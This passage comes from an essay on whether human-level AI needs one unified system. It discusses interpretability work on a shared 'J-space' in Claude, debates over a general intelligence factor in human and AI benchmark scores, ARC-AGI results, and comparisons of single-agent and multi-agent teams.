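This design makes it possible to share information, but whether a model does so depends on its training. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they measured how small changes to the running state would affect the words the model might produce, immediately or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gave them a pattern for each word in the model's vocabulary. A state that contains the "spider" pattern makes the model more likely to mention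 spiders if the occasion arises. They call the set of states built from a few of these patterns the J-space.

As Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, "spider" appears in the J-space, though not in the text. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed to 6. Similar edits worked in 70 per cent of trials with 50 two-step questions.

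Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the capital, the language and the continent, which suggests that different parts of the network used the same representation of the country. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), J-space patterns also have far more connections than ordinary ones, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 edits worked, or 101 when the edits were made at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the edit. Parts of the network may share those concepts in a form that the method misses, or may not share them at all.

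Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was working on a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the most active J-space contents reduced performance on two-step reasoning almost to zero, but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or judgements of a text's mood. So a general system may need widely shared information only for some of its work, mainly when it has to use a result in a way that isn't already routine.

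Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and two colleagues are more cautious in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They accept that some representations are unusually accessible, but are not convinced that these form a unified stream. For example, representations useful for arithmetic might influence the network by different routes from those useful for fiction, and the two might barely affect each other. The method also selects patterns that can strongly affect what the model says, so their influence might be a result of how they were selected.

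The experiments also do not identify separate modules that a workspace could connect. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a mixture of different mechanisms running in parallel.

### A workspace that connects real modules

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built a small language model with separate modules. One reads who is holding each object, another reads where each person is, and they can exchange information only through a workspace. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine who is holding the football with where that person is.

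In one example, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. He and Wu inserted a message from another story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the module that tracks people's locations ignored the message, the model would answer "room" when asked where the football is. If the module passed on the other story's answer, the model would say "kitchen". If the module combined the message that Bill has the football with its own record of Bill's location, the model would say "hospital". Across the tests, the model gave the combined answer 97 per cent of the time.

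Two modules with restricted access can therefore answer questions together that neither could answer alone, if they have a channel and learn to use it. Another model had a workspace but learned to barely use it. Two others differed only in their training data, yet one combined information and the other passed on finished answers. The worlds were tiny, with four objects, four people and four places, but the main result also held in worlds twice as large.

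### What a transformer cannot reach

Attention covers only the context, the text the model can process at one time. A longer context gives the model more information to use but makes selection harder, because the attention weights must add up to one. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 10 and all the others have a score of 0. Among 1,000 other tokens, it gets e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 1,000), or about 96 per cent of the weight. Among a million, it gets about 2 per cent, and it would need a score of about 17 to get 96 per cent again. Training can make the scores more selective, and models compute many sets of attention weights at once, but selecting what is relevant from a long context is still a form of the frame problem.

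Mamba models instead carry forward a running state of fixed size, which saves memory but means they must compress earlier input. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) extends the search for a global workspace to these models.

In a standard transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The final layers can't send a conclusion back to the first, except through text that the model generates and then reads. Dehaene and Naccache contrast this with the brain, where loops of activity can sustain a thought. Writing helps make up for the difference. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing J-space contents hurt performance on school maths problems much less when the model could write out its working.

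Memory after training is a more serious limit. A model carries nothing from one conversation into the next unless the product adds a memory, and then a search program must choose which saved notes the model sees. If the program searches for "coffee" and the useful note is about laptop repairs, the model may never see that note. An agent that can keep searching as it works has a better chance of finding it. Without such help, a model has wide access to the current text but little access to earlier conversations, which falls far short of the system-wide learning that Thórisson and Nivel wanted.

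### Shared information without one self

Fodor's argument rules out a general intelligence made of programs that cannot share what they know, such as a chess program running beside a translator. It does not require all knowledge to be in one store, since fifty stores that exchange information well could also use what they know about the water main to reason about the restaurant. Nor does it require the knowledge to belong to a single self, since two detectives who pin their findings to the same board can solve a case that neither could solve alone.

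Language models offer some evidence that a workspace can exist without a particular point of view. Gurnee and colleagues found such a workspace, the J-space, even in a base model (one that has not had post-training). The base model's J-space does not seem to favour any point of view. When a user unknowingly describes taking a dangerous dose of medicine, warnings appear in the assistant's J-space while it is still reading the message, but in the base model they appear only once it starts to write a reply. The researchers allow that a base model could have some other kind of self that would be hard to recognise, but its workspace exists before training gives it the assistant's point of view.

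## Whether intelligence is a few general principles or many separate skills

Parts that share information can still work in different ways. Doctors in a hospital read each other's notes, but reading a heart trace and reading an X-ray take different knowledge and habits. Some researchers think a general intelligence has to be more unified than that, with a few general principles underlying most of its abilities. Others reply that people aren't unified in this way either, so it makes no sense to demand it of a machine.

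### More with less

Krakauer and colleagues regard intelligence as doing "more with less", which means explaining more and more things with a modest set of ideas. Their model case is the inverse square law. At twice the distance from a lamp, light spreads over four times the area, so each patch of wall gets a quarter as much. The same law holds for gravity, the force between electric charges and sound in the open air, so someone who has learned it in one of these subjects can use it in the others after changing a few details.

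Engineers give a calculator separate methods for different functions, and its method for square roots doesn't help it compute a function they left out. Krakauer and colleagues call it capable but not intelligent, because it cannot draw analogies between its methods or turn one into another. They think the same would be true of a vast collection of calculators, and they add that gifted mathematicians are usually rather poor at calculation. They suspect that language models are closer to the calculators, using huge numbers of parameters to add one ability after another.

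Krakauer and colleagues also stress how quickly people can pick up an idea from a few words. In one experiment they cite, monkeys and people learned by trial and error which symbols went together, when the right pairs depended on a hidden context. In both, the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, developed the same kind of activity pattern, which reflected the context. But people could also form the pattern within minutes if someone explained the rule. They say nobody has yet shown this in a language model. Language models do follow new written instructions without retraining, but it is an open question whether they do so by forming a compact rule or by drawing on thousands of similar cases from training.

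Part of this disagreement is about the word "intelligence". If it means doing more with less, a collection of calculators can't have it, however much the collection can do. But whether an AI is human-level depends only on what it can do. To support premise 1, that human-level work requires one unified system, a defender has to show that some human-level work is beyond any collection of separate skills.

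A few general rules can cover many tasks, which is a good reason to expect intelligence to rely on them. Suppose a task can vary in ten ways, with three options for each. A system with a separate skill for every version of the task needs 3¹⁰, or 59,049, skills. A system that knows how to handle each option needs only 30 rules, as long as the options don't affect one another. Real tasks vary in far more than ten ways, but their options often do affect one another, and then the rules need many exceptions.

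### Experts on unfamiliar ground

Daniel Kilov of the Australian National University argues in *Emergence is Overrated* that people mostly do "more with more". He thinks they solve new problems by accumulating knowledge of particular subjects, and only rarely by applying a principle from one subject to another.

A famous experiment seems to support him. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had people read about a general attacking a fortress. A large force would have set off mines in the roads, so he sent small groups along different roads to arrive together. Gick and Holyoak then asked the participants how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays, when any ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

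According to Kilov, only 3 of 15 people solved the medical problem when the story seemed to be part of a memory test. About one person in ten solves it without the story. When the researchers told people to use the story, the success rate ranged from 76 per cent (counting partial solutions) to 100 per cent. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that this hint helped significantly.

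This is weaker evidence against general principles than it looks, because most people could apply the idea from the siege story to the tumour problem once they knew the story was relevant. They failed to think of it at the right moment, which is another case of Fodor's problem of picking out relevant knowledge. Putting the principle into words seems to help. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) had people read two stories of this kind and describe what the stories had in common. Those who described the shared principle better were also more likely to apply it to the tumour problem.

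Sometimes people can't apply a method to a new problem even when they are reminded of it. Kilov cites an experiment in which college students learned to plan a garden bed by finding the least common multiple of several numbers. They then had to use the same method to arrange the members of a band. Only 50 to 68 per cent succeeded, even when the experimenters told them which numbers in the two problems corresponded. Applying a principle to a new subject takes some knowledge of that subject as well as the old one.

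Experts often do badly when a task changes slightly, even though they should have the best grasp of their subject's principles. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. Radiologists, who search images for a living, are no better than other people at finding the hidden man in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Surgeons' years of experience did not predict their performance on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery, but earlier practice on that simulator did. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices when experimenters changed the rules of the game.

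Kilov, who collects these findings, thinks performing at the top forces people to specialise. Magnus Carlsen could beat a weak chess player with any opening, but against someone nearly as good he has far fewer to choose from.

The chess and medical results mainly show that fast, practised perception is narrow. A random chess position contains no plans or threats for chess principles to explain, and medical principles don't help with finding a man in a striped jumper. The bridge result is better evidence about principles, because the players still had a game to reason about and their expertise hindered them.

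In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a chess match in which both players had computer help. He had beaten the same opponent 4–0 a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kilov infers that Kasparov was the stronger player mainly because he was better at recognising patterns and calculating quickly, and adds that it would be absurd not to call these abilities intelligence. That seems right, although both players still had to supply the strategy.

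Kilov accepts that real unification happens, as with the inverse square law. But he thinks such cases are uncommon and may owe a lot to luck. If thousands of scientists look for unifying principles, a few will succeed several times by chance. He compares them to ten thousand people who each toss a coin twenty times, and expects about ten to get 15 or more heads. The correct figure is about 200, which strengthens his argument. He also cites a 2016 study by Sinatra and colleagues, which found that a scientist's most influential paper can come at any point in their sequence of papers. But the study also found that some scientists' papers have more impact than others' throughout their careers, which luck alone would not explain.

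Many people can use a principle that only one person had to discover. Newton found the law of gravity, and schoolchildren now learn it in an afternoon. How much an AI needs to make such discoveries itself depends on whose work it has to match. An AI that only had to do an ordinary worker's job might manage with a large stock of separate skills, but one that had to outdo the best scientists would also need to find new principles, or some substitute for them.

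### Narrow skills from one way of learning

Kilov concludes that if brittle human expertise counts as intelligence, so should a system of millions of specialised modules. He calls such a system an archipelago because its modules, like islands, are only weakly linked. But people can improve at tasks outside their expertise. A radiologist who is bad at finding Waldo, for example, can get better with practice. An archipelago would also need a way to handle tasks that none of its modules covers.

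*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an essay on an internet forum, describes two ways a system could be generally intelligent. A compact intelligence has a method that works in every domain that matters, so getting better at one thing makes it better at others. An ensemble has many narrow methods, plus a procedure that chooses among them or creates a new one for an unfamiliar problem. Improving in one domain then does little for the others.

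Brains have features of both general principles and separate skills. Damage to one area can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, and in extremely rare cases the reverse happens. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they do better with human faces. Yet in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading Braille, so the same tissue can learn very different skills, even if each is narrow.

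Kilov's evidence is therefore mostly about what people have learned, and it doesn't rule out common principles in how they learn. It might be possible to describe the learning process briefly even if describing everything learned would take far longer. For example, one simple training procedure sets a language model's billions of parameters. What a network learns need not all be narrow, since small networks sometimes replace memorised cases with a general rule during training.

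### The general factor in human test scores

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether people have a single general ability. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common, so the scores are positively correlated. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and a correlation of 0 means they have no tendency to rise and fall together.

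Factor analysis, a statistical method, can summarise these correlations with a single number for each person, the general factor or *g*. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in intelligence test scores. It also predicts school results, income and health. It may do so because it is a real property of the brain that affects every kind of thinking, or it may only summarise the scores, as a share index summarises prices without causing them.

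Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that Spearman's calculations could not settle the question. If you throw some dice and note the total, then rethrow half of them and note the new total, the two totals will correlate at 0.5 over many repetitions, because the dice you left on the table count towards both. Thomson imitated ten mental tests with 145 dice, none of which counted towards more than five tests. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, as if testing 36 boys. The scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor, although Thomson had built the tests without one.

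In a later version, Thomson supposed that the mind contains many independent elements and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Suppose there are 100 elements, which vary in strength from person to person, and each test adds up the strengths of 50. An element in one test has an even chance of being in another, so two tests share 25 elements on average. If all the elements vary equally, the correlation between the tests is about

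r = 25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5.

Ten tests like this will appear to have a strong general factor. When K tests all correlate with one another at r, the largest single component accounts for this share of the variation in scores:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 5.5/10, or 55 per cent. That is within the usual range for human intelligence tests, even though the model contains 100 unrelated elements and no single ability behind all ten tests.

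In *A gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson merely cut general ability into pieces, since every element can contribute to any test. But if the pieces are independent, they are not one mechanism, even if they are called "general ability". Tredoux also points out that the steps of a complex problem depend on one another, so something has to organise the work. This second objection is harder to answer, because Thomson's model only adds up the elements' contributions.

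In *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, Willerman and Bailey (1987) think Thomson's sampling model is probably wrong because some abilities correlate even though they seem to depend on separate parts of the brain. Those correlations still wouldn't require a single general ability. Serpico and Frixione describe a theory in which different abilities help each other develop. For example, a child who reads well may learn more mathematics from books, so reading and mathematics would become correlated even if they began as separate abilities.

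*Measuring mental capacity* compares Thomson's and Spearman's models and finds them statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain. Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, because the correlations were compatible with general ability even though they did not prove it exists.

### The general factor in AI benchmark scores

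AI models have a general factor too, and it is larger than the human one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. The research group Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, which is not much lower than the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. Thomson's model would produce a correlation of 0.68 if each test drew on 68 of the 100 elements.

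Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better at almost everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that comparing models released years apart therefore makes almost any two benchmarks look related. In the same way, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary in a group of small children and adults.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove this effect by adjusting for release date. The analysis used scores on twelve benchmarks in July 2026 for 96 model versions, some of them the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. The largest factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks had in common before the adjustment, and 59.6 per cent after it. The size of this drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop.

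The benchmarks measured only one factor by the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. Yet a model's scores on three factors predicted its results on tests of professional work slightly better than its average score did, explaining 81 per cent of the variation instead of 77. The average score did better with a different family of prediction methods, but those methods fitted the data less well. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between current models, but probably not all of them.

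Developers may also be making their models less alike. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among seven models from the year to March 2024, but 77 per cent among seven from the following six months. Krakauer, who also made the "more with less" argument with co-authors, thinks that specialised training and tools are turning AI models into something like Minsky's society of mind. But the samples are very small, and he could not confirm a second factor statistically.

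The number of factors also depends on the tests and on the rule for counting them. Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), describes one earlier analysis that found three factors and another that found a general factor plus one more. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a creativity factor among 83 models. This factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variation across six creative domains, and for 76.8 per cent after the researchers removed the effect of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

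Even a very large general factor would not show that AI models have one underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of that work because customers want all the abilities.

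Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern in the scores. Several Claude models did unusually well on agentic tasks but less well on vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits apparently did not spread to everything else.

### Learning new rules on the spot

A more direct test of generality is to give a system a problem that nobody has prepared it for. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. His alternative, ARC-AGI, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change, such as filling in every enclosed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers helps little.

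ARC-AGI puzzles seem to measure something that other benchmarks miss. In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compared models and people on many benchmarks and found that four skills predicted the scores much better than one. The puzzles helped define one of the four, separate from scientific knowledge and from work as an agent. In August 2026, the best models were ahead of every group of people on scientific knowledge, but human experts still led on the puzzle skill. The exact number of skills is less certain, because 94 per cent of the possible scores were missing and the analysis needed extra assumptions to reach an answer.

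Scores on the puzzles have risen quickly. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent. By November, according to results Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he reports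 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

These models can therefore learn unfamiliar rules as they work, which a calculator with a fixed list of functions cannot do. Developers may have trained them on many similar games, but if that practice prepares a model for games with different rules, the model has learned something more general than the games it practised on. It is less clear how far this flexibility extends beyond small games, for example to a new job where the goals change and mistakes take months to show up.

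The scores are much weaker evidence of how the models are organised. A model might solve a game by forming a compact theory of how the game works, or by trying one learned trick after another until one works. A collection of specialised modules could also do well if it had a good way to choose and combine them. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored almost 30 points higher on the adapted setup, so the result depends partly on the system around the model.

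Melanie Mitchell, another author of the "more with less" argument, says in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. One of her cautionary examples is Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements by the people around him. This became clear when the questioners did not know the answers. Changing the ARC games in a similar way could help show how a model plays them. If the model has learned a general rule, it should still do well when the rule reappears with different colours, shapes and controls, whereas a model that relies on separate tricks may have to start almost from scratch.

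## Whether many cooperating systems could reach human level and beyond

Kilov's archipelago of experts is a theory about minds, but the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) described something similar for the whole AI industry in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He preferred to look at how developers build AI systems and what the systems do for people. He argued against the common picture of superintelligence arriving as a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become smarter. He thought this picture borrowed too much from models of human decision-makers.

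### AI as a growing set of services

In Drexler's account, a service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document. It can do this far better than any person without having plans for anything else.

AI research also consists of tasks, such as collecting data, designing networks, training them and testing the results. Each of these could become a service. Better services would speed up work on the next ones, so progress could become self-reinforcing across a whole industry without any single system rewriting itself.

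One of the services would be to develop new services. Suppose a wind-farm operator wants to predict when a new kind of turbine will fail, and no existing service can do it. One service could gather the turbines' records, another could train a model on them, and a third could test the model on failures it hasn't seen. The operator would then have a new narrow tool. Drexler calls this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services, and he equates general intelligence with this ability to develop new capabilities. The system can supply agents as one kind of product without having to be an agent itself.

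A fixed collection of narrow programs couldn't help the wind-farm operator. But services that build other services have to interpret requests about turbines, contracts and kidneys, so they can't all be as narrow as AlphaGo. Drexler allows for this by arguing that a service with a bounded task can still draw on broad knowledge of the world. Translating "the box is in the pen", for example, is easier if you know that a box won't fit inside a fountain pen.

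### A patchwork of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of many less general agents that reach general intelligence by working together. The agents would route each task to whichever of them had the best skills or tools for it. If no single agent could do it, they would split it up, reframe it or work on it jointly.

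In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, plans and assigns the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to find trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could also form without an orchestrator, if agents can find one another and borrow or buy the skills they lack. That requires common standards for exchanging requests and results. Developers have begun to publish such standards, including the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. A patchwork might grow slowly as agents add skills, or suddenly if someone introduces an orchestrator that assigns work much better.

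The economic case for a patchwork is that the best models cost too much for most jobs. Businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, which creates demand for specialised agents and for software that picks the right one. This explains why specialists might survive alongside general models, but it doesn't show that the specialists would together form a general intelligence. A company that uses a cheap model to sort its invoices has no reason to connect it to one that designs bridges.

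In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) make a mathematical case for specialists. They argue that a single model trained on very different tasks has to compromise between the best settings for each, and that specialists need much less data. Suppose all the tasks together vary in D independent ways, but each task varies in only d. In their analysis, a generalist's error after training on N examples shrinks like N^(−1/D), and a specialist's like N^(−1/d). To halve its error, the generalist therefore needs 2ᴰ times as many examples, which is about a million times as many if D is 20. A specialist with a d of 5 needs only 32 times as many.

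The calculation assumes that the generalist can't learn on its own that its problems fall into simpler groups. Large networks can often do this, and can use different parts of themselves for different tasks. Some language models have internal sub-networks and a mechanism that sends each token to a few of them, so an argument for specialists may be an argument for one model with specialists inside it. Liao and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of specialists, but as they write it, both of its terms grow with the number of specialists. The best number would therefore always be one, unless splitting the work further also makes each specialist's task simpler.

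Tomašev and colleagues propose a test for when a patchwork of cooperating systems has reached general intelligence. The network must routinely solve tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. A network that hired people for narrow jobs could still pass in a weaker sense, provided that the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. The test doesn't specify how many kinds of thinking are enough, and its result depends on how much time and money the members get when they try a task alone.

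### One agent against a team

A team of agents can look better than a single agent simply because it does more work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a lead agent that plans a search and creates subagents to carry it out in parallel. A team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's own research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the work and found them, but the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

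But Anthropic also found that single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams about 15 times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The single agent might have found more of the board members if it could have used nearly four times as many tokens.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to make the comparison fair. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work. Single agents and teams had the same tools and instructions, and the same maximum number of reasoning rounds in total. In some teams an orchestrator assigned the work and combined the results. In others the agents debated with nobody in charge, or worked separately while a program joined their answers together without comparing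 them. These are the average success rates on five of the six kinds of work, in per cent:

| Work | One agent | Team with orchestrator | Debating team | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 61 | 55 |
| Web research | 32 | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 62 | 66 | 56 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 51 | 49 | 44 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 33 | 17 |

Across all the tasks and team designs, the average effect of using a team was close to zero, but the results included a gain of 81 per cent in financial analysis and a loss of 70 per cent in crafting. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to help when a single agent succeeded less than about 45 per cent of the time, and to reduce performance when it succeeded more often. They suggest that a strong single agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination still adds overhead.

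Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested this rule on customer service. One agent in each team talked to a simulated customer, another read and changed the company's database, and a third gave advice on company policy. The team worked under a resource limit calculated from what a single agent used. On average, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. In the two cases where the rule predicted that the team would do better, its success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

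The team was seriously handicapped because its orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. A better-designed team might have done better, but a single agent can't have this problem because it both plans and makes the changes. Yang and Shi also found that the results could depend heavily on which model played the customer. In one case, changing that model turned a tie into a 10-point win for the team.

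### Why splitting the work can help or hurt

Financial analysis suits a team of agents because its parts are largely independent. In the runs that Kim and colleagues examined, one agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings, and another assessed the effects on the business. The orchestrator needed only their findings.

The question about board members is similar. If there are 70 companies and each takes three minutes, one agent needs three and a half hours and ten agents need 21 minutes. Each agent also starts with an empty context, so details about one company don't crowd out another. If an agent makes a mistake about one company, the other answers can still be right.

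Crafting tasks are often short chains of steps. A single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe and putting six blocks of diorite in the crafting grid. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the materials and a third did the crafting, even though every agent could already see which materials were available. Dividing the work gave the agents more messages to write and read, which left less of the budget for the task.

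A rule of computing called Amdahl's law sets a limit on what extra workers can achieve. If a share s of the work has to happen in order, n workers can be at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one. When half the work has to happen in order, ten agents are at most 1.8 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than twice as fast. Each handover can also lose something. If an agent passes on everything the next one needs 95 per cent of the time, a chain of 20 handovers will work perfectly only 36 per cent of the time.

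Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a theorem from information theory to explain this kind of loss. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything available to a single agent, and M the messages that agents in a team write from C. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

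where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A perfect reasoner with access to C will therefore do at least as well as one that sees only M.

They tested real models on questions that require finding several facts in sequence, such as where the wife of a company's founder was born. With a limit of 1,000 tokens for thinking, single agents averaged 42 per cent, and teams that passed the work from one agent to the next averaged 38 per cent. With 10,000 tokens, single agents averaged about 43 per cent, but teams that debated or took on different roles had almost caught up, at 42 per cent.

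Real agents also fail to use everything they have read. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30 per cent of the tokens in the material with random ones, the single agent still did better than the team, but when they replaced 70 per cent, the team did better. The theorem also assumes that one agent could have all the information. A team that reads the annual reports of 70 companies may gather far more than any one agent can hold in its context. The theorem therefore favours a single agent mainly on problems small enough for one agent to take in whole.

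A better-organised team may be able to handle tasks with many dependent steps. Li, Li and Huang (2026) report in *AutoSwarm* that their teams beat both single agents and other teams, including on the crafting game where the earlier teams did badly. Before an agent starts work, its supervisor specifies what it has to deliver and how a reviewer will judge the result. An agent that needs another agent's result can't begin until the reviewer has accepted it, which stops many mistakes from reaching later steps. Most of the systems in the crafting comparison used the same model at its highest reasoning setting. That setting doesn't limit a team's total computation, so some of the advantage may come from doing more work.

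### Work that needs the whole picture

Some work seems to need one mind that can see all of it. For example, a novelist who changes the murderer in chapter 20 has to remember the clue in chapter 3. If different agents write the two chapters, nobody may notice that they contradict each other.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this problem when it tested how well language models could act as orchestrators that split up a task, create workers and combine the results. Combining was generally the weakest step, especially when the team had to write a long survey article or fill in a large table. The best team scored only 10 out of 100 at working out why a computer system had failed, which required combining clues from several kinds of records. But the single models in the comparison scored about 3 at most, so splitting the work was not the only difficulty.

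One reply is that people also divide work that nobody fully understands. No engineer knows every part of an airliner. Wing designers need to know what loads the wing must carry and where it joins the body, but they can ignore the cabin lights. But someone still has to choose boundaries that let the teams work separately, and a novel has fewer natural ones than an airliner.

A network could also give the whole novel to one agent and use the others to check dates and spelling. This solves the problem, but it makes the patchwork hypothesis more demanding, because a network is only about as good as its best member on work that can't be divided. To reach human level, the network would need at least one member that could keep as much connected material in view as a person can.

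### How large the pieces are

The economist Robin Hanson asked in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 blog post prompted by Drexler's proposal, whether AI abilities will come in small pieces or large lumps. Small pieces would let many companies each supply a few abilities and trade with one another, as companies do in most industries, while large lumps might let one system do so much that it needs little from the others. Hanson expected smaller pieces, because most innovation has come in many modest steps.

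A single trained language model can now do work that used to need many separate systems. But developers still work separately on improving particular abilities, and the uneven scores of the Claude models suggest that these improvements don't always spread to other abilities. That leaves some room for specialized systems, although they now have to compete with a general model that is already fairly good at the same tasks.

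### Whether the orchestrator is the unified mind

A defender of premise 1, that human-level work requires one unified system, could say that a team with an orchestrator is really a single mind with helpers. Wang proposed a very similar design, in which a general core controls specialised tools.

The choice of orchestrator matters. When Gao and colleagues gave every orchestrator the same pool of models to use as workers, the average score across eight tasks was 25 with Qwen3-30B as the orchestrator and 50 with GPT-5.4. Companies also train models to orchestrate. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot used trial and error with rewards to train its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 subagents. Its successor, K2.6, can direct up to 300.

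Yet the orchestrator contributed little to the largest gain that Kim and colleagues found, which was on financial analysis. Teams that debated without an orchestrator did almost as well as teams that had one, and even teams of agents that never communicated did far better than a single agent.

An orchestrator also doesn't need to know what its team knows. Gao and colleagues didn't let their orchestrators use tools or answer questions directly, and hid part of the material from them. Such an orchestrator is like a manager who reads summaries. It can give a team one set of goals while the information stays spread among the workers. None of this requires the team to be a single subject.

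A better reply for the defender of premise 1 is that the agents in these experiments are not narrow, because each runs on a language model that can already discuss almost anything. The results show that general systems can sometimes do more together, but not that narrow systems can become general by cooperating. The tiny model by He and Wu, with its separate modules for objects and people, is closer to the right test. A larger version could give each agent knowledge of only one field and then test the team on unfamiliar problems that cross several fields.

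### Teams of copies

Since 2019, companies have developed general models and then put them to work in teams, often as copies of one model with different instructions. Drexler's system of bounded services doesn't describe these teams very well, because their members are too general to be a market of narrow tools. The picture of a lone superintelligent agent doesn't fit very well either, because the members work in separate contexts and exchange messages.

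Drexler anticipated part of this. Language models write software and help with AI research, so they provide the service of building new services. People also use them for many bounded tasks. But the same general model often provides all these services, and companies increasingly sell it as an agent.

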